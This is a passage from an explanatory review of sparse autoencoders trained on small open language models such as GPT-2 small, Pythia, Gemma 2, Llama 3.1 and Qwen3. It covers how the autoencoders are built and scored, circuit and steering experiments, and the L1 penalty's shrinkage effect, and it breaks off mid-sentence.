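# Sparse autoencoders trained on small open language models: what they recover and where they fail

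## What a sparse autoencoder is, and the small models it has been trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, picked from a long list that it learns during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs on language models in the hope that each direction will stand for one thing a person can name, such as legal citations, closing brackets or apologies. Training uses no labels, only vectors of numbers taken from inside the model. People find out afterwards what a direction might mean by looking at the text that activates it.

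Almost nobody outside the company that built a model can repeat such work unless the model's weights are free to download. Most of the public evidence about SAEs therefore comes from open models, and mostly from small ones.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In a transformer, the standard design, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts take the token's running vector, called the residual stream, as input and add their output back to it. Later layers receive the results of earlier ones only through the residual stream, which is why Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call it a bottleneck in *Gemma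 Scope*. An activation is the vector for a given token at a chosen point in the model, such as the residual stream after the eighth layer or the numbers inside one MLP.

The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A neuron is one of the entries between the two matrices. With the common function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, a neuron is either off or on to some degree. This makes neurons the obvious first candidates for units with a meaning. There is no similar reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to have meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings. If you apply an invertible linear transformation to the vectors and undo it in the weights that follow,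 the model behaves identically although every coordinate has changed.

Individual neurons are also poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If most neurons are like this, a list of what each one does will not explain much about the model.

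One possible reason is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a model may represent many more features (properties of the input, such as "this is Korean") than it has neurons or dimensions. It could do so by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in tiny networks that had to compress made-up features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were often active, it stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. As the features became rarer, it began to store more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles.

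Five directions spread evenly around a plane lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. This effect is called interference. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias can remove a single interference term of 0.31, but only while few features are active at once, since several such terms can add up to what looks like an active feature. Sparsity therefore matters, and so does the nonlinearity, since a purely linear version of the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

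Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common, mutually exclusive features. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. The group had tried to train models without superposition, and concluded from this reasoning and from failed experiments that such models would not have monosemantic neurons either. That left the option of decomposing the activations of an ordinary model after training.

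### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation with n entries. An SAE computes from it M numbers, nearly all of them zero, and uses those to rebuild x:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The top line is the encoder and the bottom line is the decoder. Each of the M entries of f is the strength of one hidden unit, called a latent, on that token. Each column of the matrix W_dec is a latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its strength. Many papers use "feature" for both the SAE's unit and the property that the language model supposedly represents. Lieberum and colleagues call the unit a "latent", a useful distinction because much of the dispute among researchers is about whether latents match features.

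Training adjusts the matrices and the biases (the b terms) over millions or billions of activations so as to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The bracket adds up the strengths of all the latents (an L1 penalty), and the constant λ sets how heavily that sum counts. Training usually also fixes every decoder direction at length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming any sparser by halving all its strengths and doubling the length of its directions. Later designs replace the L1 penalty with other ways to enforce sparsity, such as keeping only the k largest strengths.

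A case small enough to do by hand shows what the penalty accomplishes. Take activations with two entries and an SAE with three latents, whose decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1. The activation to rebuild is (1.2, 1.6), and there are two simple ways of doing it exactly:

- the third latent alone, at strength 2, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6);
- the other two together, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6.

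The squared error is zero either way. The penalty is 2λ for the single latent and 2.8λ for the pair, so training favours the single latent. No combination of these directions could reconstruct the activation exactly with a penalty below 2λ, because the activation has length 2 and a sum of scaled unit vectors cannot be longer than their total strength.

The encoder has to produce that answer in one step, without searching, and it can. With input weights (10/9, 10/9) and a bias of −10/9, the third latent outputs 2 on (1.2, 1.6) and 0 on (1, 0) and (0, 1). With weights (1, −0.75) and no bias, the first latent outputs 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on the other two inputs. With weights (−4/3, 1) and no bias, the second outputs 1 on (0, 1) and 0 on the other two. None of these input weights equals the corresponding decoder direction. Some early SAEs forced the two to be equal, which would fail here because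 the first latent would need a bias of −1.2 or lower to output 0 on (1.2, 1.6), and would then also output 0 on (1, 0).

If the language model in this example really had one feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8), the SAE has found it, but if the model had two independent features that happened to be active together at 1.2 and 1.6, the SAE has combined them into one. The loss is the same in both cases, and it doesn't measure what the language model is doing.

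Three numbers describe almost every SAE. The dictionary size, M, is the number of latents. Dividing M by n gives the expansion factor, which is 1.5 in the toy case and commonly between 8 and 32 in practice. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction reproduces, calculated as one minus the ratio of the average ‖x − x̂‖² to the average ‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the mean activation. An SAE that always output the mean would score 0, and one that reconstructed every activation perfectly would score 1. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is one minus the explained variance.

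Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, reports typical values for autoencoders with about 25,000 latents at each of twelve points in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. L0 rose from 12 at the earliest point to 71 at the tenth, while explained variance fell from 99 to 92 percent, so a few dozen directions reconstruct most of a vector with 768 entries. Explained variance doesn't measure how much the missing few percent matters to the model. It also depends on which tokens are included in the average, because a few activations can be much longer than the rest and dominate any squared quantity. Lieberum and colleagues leave out the special tokens that open and close a text, and the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, discards extremely long activations, which it found most often at the first token of an input.

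### Where the method came from

The mathematics behind sparse autoencoders is older than language models. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed that the visual cortex might encode images as sparse combinations of patterns from an overcomplete set, meaning one with more patterns than dimensions. Sparse coding, also called sparse dictionary learning, grew into a field with many algorithms for finding such sets.

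In the interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, tested whether the simplest of these would work for neural networks. They began with artificial data, drawing twice as many random directions as there were dimensions and mixing a few into each data point. Some directions were more common than others, and some were likely to occur together. They then trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on this data and compared each true direction with the closest decoder direction. The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely over penalties spanning nearly a factor of ten, and with dictionaries from one to eight times the right size. This mildly surprised them, because they had thought an SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. That did happen when the penalty was too weak,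 so a low reconstruction error did not prove that the SAE had recovered the true directions. They also tried MLP activations from a small six-layer transformer, but the indirect signs of success looked different enough from those in the artificial data that they called for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

Two papers in the autumn of 2023 brought the method to wider notice. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked on the smallest kind of transformer that has an MLP, with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations and studied one run with 4,096 latents in detail. They had also tried stronger dictionary-learning algorithms. They chose the SAE partly because it scales to large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might extract structure the language model itself cannot use. An SAE's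 encoder, one matrix and a ReLU, is about as powerful as an MLP layer. They were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are just a convenient description, but they took the recurrence of similar latents across different models as a sign that features exist beyond any single model.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, two downloadable models from a family that the non-profit EleutherAI trained for research. Each SAE was trained on 5 to 50 million activations, which took under an hour on one graphics card. They tied the encoder's weights to the decoder's, which fails in the toy case above, and noted that separate weights kept more latents working in MLP layers. Their main finding was that a language model's descriptions of latents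 predicted when those latents fired better than its descriptions of neurons, or of directions found by older statistical methods, predicted when those were active. This advantage had nearly disappeared by the final layer.

In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats this work as the point when the method moved from small to large models. Researchers elsewhere found it hard to build on those results because the models remained closed.

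### The small open models and their public SAEs

"Small open model" here means a language model with downloadable weights and at most about nine billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The table lists the models that appear most often in the literature. The one-layer GELU model is an open stand-in for the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, with a smoother function in place of ReLU.

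| Model | Activation dimension | Usual dictionary size | Expansion factor | Tokens used to train the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer GELU model | 2,048 (MLP neurons) | 16,384 | 8 | – |
| Pythia 70M to 410M | 512 to 1,024 | 256 to 8,192 | 0.5 to 8 | 5 to 50 million |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | about 25,000 | 32 | 300 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 or 65,536 | 7 or 28 | 4 or 8 billion |
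| Llama 3 8B (version 3.1) | 4,096 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 8 or 32 | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 16 | – |

The rows differ in several respects at once. An SAE from 2023 may have been trained on a thousandth as much data as one from 2024, so a difference between Pythia and Gemma can come from the SAEs as much as from the language models.

The computing power needed to train SAEs is a major reason research has concentrated on a few models. Bloom could train an SAE on GPT-2 small in three hours, and picked that model because interpretability researchers had already studied it extensively. Larger models need much more computing power. For Gemma Scope, a collection covering every layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 million gigabytes of activations. The collection has over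 400 SAEs with more than 30 million latents in total, or over 2,000 SAEs counting the versions at different sparsity levels. Few university groups could train such a collection, but all of them can download it, so later studies tend to use it.

Llama Scope did the same for Llama 3.1 8B later in 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, covering the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for both the original and the instruction-tuned (chat) versions of each model. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four chosen layers also have SAEs with a million. In a forum post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the same team writes that it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" and offers the collection for others to use.

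In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team released SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, four of which have fewer than ten billion parameters. These SAEs cover only the residual stream, and the team trained them on text from its own unpublished collection. A month later, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) described SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained these SAEs on public text and, for the two smaller models, also covered attention and MLP outputs. They promised to publish the weights within months.

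The collections share some tools. Readers can browse individual latents and the text that activates them on the website Neuronpedia, and Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the information page for one part of the release, gives a few lines of code that load an SAE through the open library SAELens. Common access also lets researchers test one group's SAEs with another group's measures. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) re-measured the unexplained variance of 44 released SAEs, from both Gemma Scope collections, Llama Scope and OpenAI's set for GPT-2, on a single body of text.

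### Four claims about what an SAE delivers

People are enthusiastic about SAEs because of several beliefs that are easy to confuse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, separates these beliefs into recoverability, interpretability, faithfulness to the model's mechanism, and utility, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

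An SAE recovers true features if its decoder directions match the ones the language model uses. Researchers can test this directly only when they know the true features, as Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did with artificial data. In a real model the true features are unknown, so the evidence has to be indirect. In an early study, Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty and found that accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural number of active latents. They cautiously read this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition.

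The claim that latents are interpretable is weaker and easier to test. A short description of a latent should predict where it fires on text that wasn't used to write the description, including text that nearly fits it. A latent can pass this test without matching anything the model uses. In some experiments, SAEs trained on networks with randomised weights have earned average scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained networks, which also affects how much we can infer about superposition from interpretable latents.

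Testing whether latents show how the model computes requires interventions, and these can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a case in which researchers overwrote part of an activation along one direction and the model's answer changed as predicted. The direction had two components: one that tracked the concept but had no connection to the output, and one that affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried a signal from the first component into the second, changing the answer by a route that the unedited model did not use. Interventions can also miss a feature that the model does use, since deleting it may change nothing if a second pathway carries the same information.

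Finally, usefulness depends on the task and on what other methods are available. He and colleagues tried to make a chat version of Qwen3 4B refuse every request by adding one latent's decoder direction to the residual stream. On one set of test prompts, this raised refusals of unsafe requests from 69 to 95 percent and refusals of safe ones from 3 to 52 percent. Using a randomly chosen latent instead lowered refusals of the unsafe requests to 2 percent. The first latent's direction clearly affects refusal, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on it without this intervention. The comparison with a random latent also can't show whether a direction found without an SAE would have worked as well or better.

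## What the latents respond to, and how their meaning is checked

### What researchers find in the dictionaries

Researchers usually interpret a latent using its dashboard, a page that lists the passages where it fires most strongly, how often it fires, and which next tokens its decoder direction makes more likely. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* gives a few examples. At layer 2, a "President" latent makes presidents' first names more likely as the next token, and another latent fires on "c" where the tokenizer has split a word beginning with that letter. A layer 5 latent fires on short stretches of text in which someone says thanks or sorry, and a layer 10 latent responds to violence and conflict. Bloom picked these examples by eye, so they don't show how common each kind of latent is.

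Cunningham and colleagues found latents in Pythia that fire only on full stops, only on the word "the" or only on line breaks. Three of their latents fire on apostrophes in different contexts. Removing one of these from the residual stream weakened the prediction of "s", as in "let's", more than that of any other next token. The other two fire in contractions such as "we'll" and "don't". By contrast, the single coordinate of the residual stream that best represented apostrophes stood for different things at different strengths. A latent in the last layer of Pythia 70M fires inside parentheses, and the tokens it makes most likely are all versions of a closing parenthesis.

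In Gemma 2 2B, latent 3997 of a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 fires most strongly where a chatbot explains that it is an AI, according to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026). Other latents in the same model aren't tied to a particular word or subject. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) had the model copy words from random sequences, among other tasks, and looked for latents active at the end of at least 90 percent of the prompts (*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*). In each of three SAEs with about 65,000 latents, only four or five met this threshold for copying. The words involved change from prompt to prompt, so a list of them may not reveal such a latent's role in copying.

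To see how the mix changes with depth, Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read the latents' roles off the weights, without running any text. Let e be a latent's encoder weights and d its decoder direction. Each token t has an embedding u_t, the vector that the model starts from, and an unembedding v_t, which the model multiplies with the final residual stream to get the token's logit, its raw score as the next token. Leaving out a normalisation step, two products matter:

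recognition of token t = e · u_t

prediction of token t = d · v_t

A latent counts as token-aligned if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in embedding, and the scores are concentrated on few tokens. One such latent in Gemma 2 9B predicts "freezer", "refrigeration" and "chilled", and another predicts variants of the prefix "ex".

By the prediction measure, about 24 percent of Gemma 2 2B's latents are token-aligned, averaged over layers. The share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The early peak is hard to interpret because Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a latent that recognises a word can look like one that predicts it. Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices, which makes the two kinds easier to distinguish. Latents that recognise input tokens are very common at first and almost gone after a third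 of the layers, while the share that predicts output tokens rises from near zero to over half. The percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose, but the patterns across layers hardly changed when they varied those cutoffs.

They also looked for latents whose decoder directions fit the weights of the next attention layer, which determine where information moves between tokens. Removing one of these latents changed the attention pattern more than removing another of similar size at the same token, by median ratios of 9 to about 2,000. Such a latent can have a precise function without corresponding to any recognisable word.

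### Scoring descriptions with a language model

Nobody can read 16,000 dashboards per layer. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write descriptions of neurons and then tested the descriptions, a procedure now known as automated interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to latents as follows:

1. Run the model on 64-token fragments of web text, record the latent's strength at every token, and rescale the strengths to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
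2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest strengths, show five of them to GPT-4 along with the numbers, and ask what makes the latent fire.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to guess the strength at each token of ten further fragments, five where the latent fires strongly and five at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the guessed and actual strengths. This is the latent's automated interpretability score.

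A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly with the latent's activation, and 0 means they are useless. Scores varied among the first five latents at layer 1. The description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and one about the number 5 scored 0.57. "Legal terms and court case references" sounds just as clear but scored only 0.19, and a vague description about actions scored −0.11.

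The group based its reported advantage over other decompositions on averages over 150 latents or directions per method and layer. In the residual stream, they compared latents with single coordinates, random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and independent components (roughly, the directions along which the distribution of activations looks least like a bell curve). Latents scored much higher in early layers, but independent components had caught up by layer 4, the second to last. Single coordinates never did better than random directions. In the MLPs, many latents scored higher than neurons, although a large part of the dictionary never fired.

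The absolute scores may be unreliable. Half of the test fragments contain strong firings, which are easier to predict, and scores dropped considerably when the group used only random fragments, though the latents still scored higher. Random fragments are the better test in principle, but each score used only 640 tokens, and a rare latent may not fire in so little text. GPT-4 also saw only the text that activates a latent, not the latent's effects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this could partly explain the weak result in late layers, where a latent may be easier to explain by what it makes the model predict.

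Later versions mostly use easier questions and more varied examples. In detection scoring, as *Group-SAE* (2024) defines it, a language model reads a description and judges which whole passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges individual tokens. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used both. It based each description on 40 passages, four from each of ten bands of activation strength, so that the examples included weak activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests whether an evaluator can, without a description, pick out the one passage in a set that doesn't activate the latent. That passage is chosen from text that activates some other latent, rather than at random.

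The choice of test can change which SAE looks best, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that the first latents can reconstruct activations both alone and with the rest. When a language model guessed how strongly latents activate, the mean correlation was 0.74 for the innermost group of latents and 0.57 for the outermost. With fuzzing, the Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse than the alternatives because accuracy fell quickly after the first latents.

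### What a good score can hide

Bloom warned in 2024 that the strongest examples on a dashboard "can be very misleading". One way to check a latent's description is to test the latent on data labelled for another purpose. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) did this by finding the latent that best separated the two classes in each of many datasets and asking GPT-4o to describe it. For the question of whether a historical figure is male, GPT-4o described one such latent as "references to female individuals", which makes sense. Other descriptions were wrong, and some of the best latents seemed unrelated to the dataset's subject.

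Descriptions also tend to fit a latent's strong activations better than its weak ones. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* found that descriptions stayed more accurate at weak activations for transcoders, which are similar networks that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, than for SAEs. Since an SAE adds a latent's direction to the reconstruction whenever the latent is active, a description that covers only strong activations leaves out part of what the latent contributes.

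A description can also be too broad, as "apostrophes" is when it fits all three of the Pythia latents above. Tests against random text rarely expose this, because most random passages contain few of the apostrophes on which the three latents differ. Passages that activate a closely related latent would be a harder test.

The average score could mislead even if every individual score were reliable, because it usually counts each latent once, however often it fires. In a 2025 forum post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe an extreme case in which most of an SAE's latents respond to particular pairs of words and the few others reconstruct everything else. The word-pair latents are easy to describe, so the average is high, even though most of the reconstruction comes from latents nobody understands.

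The team recommends also weighting each score by frequency. If latent i has score s_i and fires on a share p_i of tokens, the weighted score is

S = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_M s_M) / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M)

The denominator equals L0, so S is the expected score of a latent drawn at random from those active on a typical token. Suppose an SAE has 15,900 latents that score 0.9 and fire on one token in 10,000, and 100 that score 0 and fire on 30 percent of tokens. The unweighted average is 0.89. But on a typical token only 1.6 of the 32 or so active latents score 0.9, so the weighted score is 0.05.

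Smith and colleagues computed both averages for several types of SAE trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary averages showed no clear pattern, but the weighted ones mostly fell as L0 rose. Latents that fired more often had lower scores at every level of sparsity. These lower scores don't prove that frequent latents are meaningless, and Smith and colleagues raise the possibility that dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, are meaningful directions that nobody has interpreted yet.

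### Circuits and the error term

None of these scores involves changing a latent and observing the effect on the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues did this for indirect object identification, a task in which a model completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They replaced the strengths of some latents in Pythia 410M with those from a sentence containing a different name. They needed to replace fewer latents than principal components to move the model's prediction a given distance towards its prediction for the new sentence.

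Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended this to whole networks of latents. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia 70M and looked for the latents behind subject-verb agreement. Their inputs came in pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The output they measured, m, was the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is". If a latent has strength a on the singular sentence and a′ on the plural one, its effect is the change in m when a′ replaces a while the sentence stays the same. Running the model once for every latent would be slow, so they estimated the effect from the gradient:

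effect ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

In practice, they averaged the gradient over ten points between a and a′, which was more accurate in early layers. They kept every latent whose effect exceeded a threshold and called these latents and the connections between them a sparse feature circuit.

To see how much of the behaviour a circuit C accounts for, they set everything outside it to its average value and calculated

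faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the complete model and ∅ is the model with everything set to its average. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough for most of the performance on held-out sentences, while it took about 1,500 neurons to reach half. Removing just a few nodes from the model was enough to destroy its performance.

Some of those nodes are error terms rather than latents. An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, so Marks and colleagues treated the remainder, x − x̂, as an additional node at each place in the network. It accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. When they left out the error nodes in the residual stream, the circuits' performance collapsed, while leaving out those for attention and MLPs did less harm. An error node is a 512-entry vector with no description, so, as they say, counting it as one unit next to a neuron isn't a fair comparison.

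The circuit analysed by hand is also less complete than the headline figure suggests. It handles sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". It has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, which means it covers only about a fifth of the measured behaviour. Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the phrase between the subject and its verb, and carry information about the subject to the end of that phrase, where the verb comes. This is a plausible account of how a small model handles agreement. Crowdworkers also rated latents as considerably more interpretable than neurons, especially latents in circuits. In another experiment, deleting latents reduced a classifier's gender bias.

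### A label that suggested the wrong cause

An explanation drawn from a latent's description can be wrong in ways that only further tests reveal. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the kind where John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply her name. The model got 79.7 percent right. They then used Bloom's SAE for layer 8 to search for latents that fired more strongly on the failures.

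The first latent, 17,491, has an automatic description on Neuronpedia, "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", with a label score of 96 out of 100. In these prompts, however, it fired when the object changing hands was "the keys" and was essentially inactive otherwise. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys and on only 19 of the other 255. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first interpreted this as the cryptographic meaning interfering with the task.

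They then removed the latent's contribution at every token of the 45 prompts. If the interpretation was right, the model should have improved, but its correct answers fell from three to two. This rules out the latent as the sole cause at that layer, though several latents acting together, or something earlier in the network, could still be responsible.

Two further checks tested whether the SAE was needed and whether the result depended on the particular prompts. A classifier using the raw residual stream predicted failures about as well as one using the 100 most discriminating latents, scoring 0.929 against 0.927 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5. When the pair repeated the search on four new random sets of prompts, the model kept failing on keys, but latent 17,491 never came first again, so the results don't support blaming a single latent for the failures. This instability is less damaging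 because the top three latents in the original ranking were nearly tied, with effect sizes of 2.93, 2.90 and 2.89, and small changes in the prompts could easily reorder them.

### Features that need several latents

Each latent has a single decoder direction, so it can represent how strongly something is present but not a position on a curve. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some features are irreducibly multi-dimensional, meaning roughly that they can't be split into independent parts with fewer dimensions. They grouped SAE latents with related decoder directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, they found circles on which the days of the week or the months of the year lie in calendar order.

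A circular arrangement is useful for arithmetic. If the seven days are evenly spaced, each step is a turn of about 51 degrees, and adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees wherever you start. Interventions indicated that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. An SAE may have a good latent for Monday and another for Tuesday, but neither description includes the order of the days, which lies in how the directions relate to one another.

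Engels and colleagues also reported that the circle is continuous, with late times of day shifting the activation towards the next day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL and disagreed. In Llama, explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" instead of a time moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted, while pushing it along a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one or two hours.

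Gupta and colleagues, who did not use SAEs, conclude that the model has seven separate states for the days of the week, which happen to lie in a ring. If nothing meaningful lies between Monday and Tuesday, an SAE that gives each day its own latent loses less information than it would if the days formed a continuous circle.

Latents can also depend on one another without forming a visible shape. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen selected three latents in Qwen3 1.7B with labels about philosophy of mind, wonder and being an AI. When they subtracted any one of the three decoder directions, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they subtracted all three, 7 of 72 answers had placeholders where ingredients or tools should have been, against 6 of 2,400 when they used random directions that changed the residual stream by a similar amount. They infer that the latents can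 substitute for one another and that the model needs at least one of them. But the edit made the residual stream about one and a half times as long as usual, so the damage could have little to do with the latents' normal role.

### What triggers a latent and what it does

Liu and Deng's separation of encoder from decoder suggests that a latent needs two descriptions, one of what activates it and one of how it affects the output. An experiment by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shows that the two can differ greatly. One latent in Qwen3 1.7B fires on statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". When asked about its identity, the model normally gave such a disclaimer 87.5 percent of the time. Adding a large amount of the latent's direction reduced that to zero, though you would expect an increase from the label. At half that amount, the model sounded like a contemplative philosopher.

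The Qwen result is uncertain because only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. The result for latent 3997 in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B is clearer, since subtracting the latent's direction replaced the disclaimer with fluent text about what "we" think. It is unclear how often such switches occur. A search through 50 Qwen latents found no further coherent ones, but the model's output was already breaking down at the strengths where they might have appeared.

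Hoang and colleagues studied a more modest intervention, removing a latent where it is already active. In Gemma 2 2B, they removed the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed. If the latent had one fixed effect, the changes would all point in roughly the same direction. They tested latents involved in recalling which country a city is in. Across three SAEs, 10,632 of these latents had enough data, and only 25 of them showed such a fixed effect. About a fifth had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. More than half fitted none of the patterns the tests could detect.

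Among latents that accompany copying, rule-following and similar tasks, 3 out of 239 affected the output in a consistent direction. A latent that helps with copying has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect can't be the same each time. These latents can still matter to a task. When nine of them were removed together in a task that required matching words to arbitrary labels, accuracy fell from 100 to 18 percent, compared with an average of 94 percent when random sets of similarly active latents were removed.

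Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a general reason why activations alone can't settle what a latent does. Let F(h) be the model's output as a function of the activation h, and let Δ be a proposed edit. For small edits, the average effect is

α = average of Δ · ∇F(h)

where ∇F is the gradient. Ordinary prompts reveal F only at the activations that they produce. Suppose those activations never vary along some direction z. Then adding a multiple of z · (h − h₀) to F, where h₀ is one of the observed activations, changes nothing that anyone could observe in the data. It does change the effect of an edit along z, by any amount and in either direction. A correlation between a latent and the model's behaviour therefore can't even guarantee the sign of the effect.

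In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the range of variation in the observed activations, partly because each group had at most eleven prompts. In a more telling test, on SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, Guo and colleagues tried to predict whether removing a latent would make the correct answer more or less likely. Gradients gave the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of the cases where removal had any effect. Predictions based on how the latent's activation varied with the output were right in only 17 to 35 percent. These predictions used only the final token's activation, so they implied no change for a latent that fires earlier in the prompt, which may help explain why they were right less than half the time.

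Computing gradients takes only one extra backward pass per prompt. Choosing latents by gradient also led to larger average effects on new prompts than choosing them by correlation. But a gradient estimate applies to a particular edit and a particular output, and it becomes less accurate as the edit gets larger, so it can't serve as a general description of what a latent does.

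## How sparsity is enforced, and what the setting does to the latents

Anyone training an SAE has to choose how many latents should be active on a typical token (the L0) and how to enforce that number. Most public SAEs use one of five methods: an L1 penalty, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK or BatchTopK. Researchers have ranked these mainly by how well the SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0, but this ranking can favour an SAE with the wrong latents.

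### The L1 penalty and shrinkage

Penalising the number of active latents directly provides no useful gradient for training, because that number changes in jumps. The L1 penalty instead uses the sum of the latents' activations, which an SAE can lower either by switching latents off or by shrinking all the activations slightly.

Take one latent whose decoder direction has length 1. Let a be the true strength of its feature and z the strength that the latent reports. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest where −2(a − z) + λ = 0, so

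z = a − λ/2

With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 2 comes out as 1.8, and any strength below 0.2 comes out as zero. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, and statisticians knew about it from L1-penalised regression long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage with the ratio

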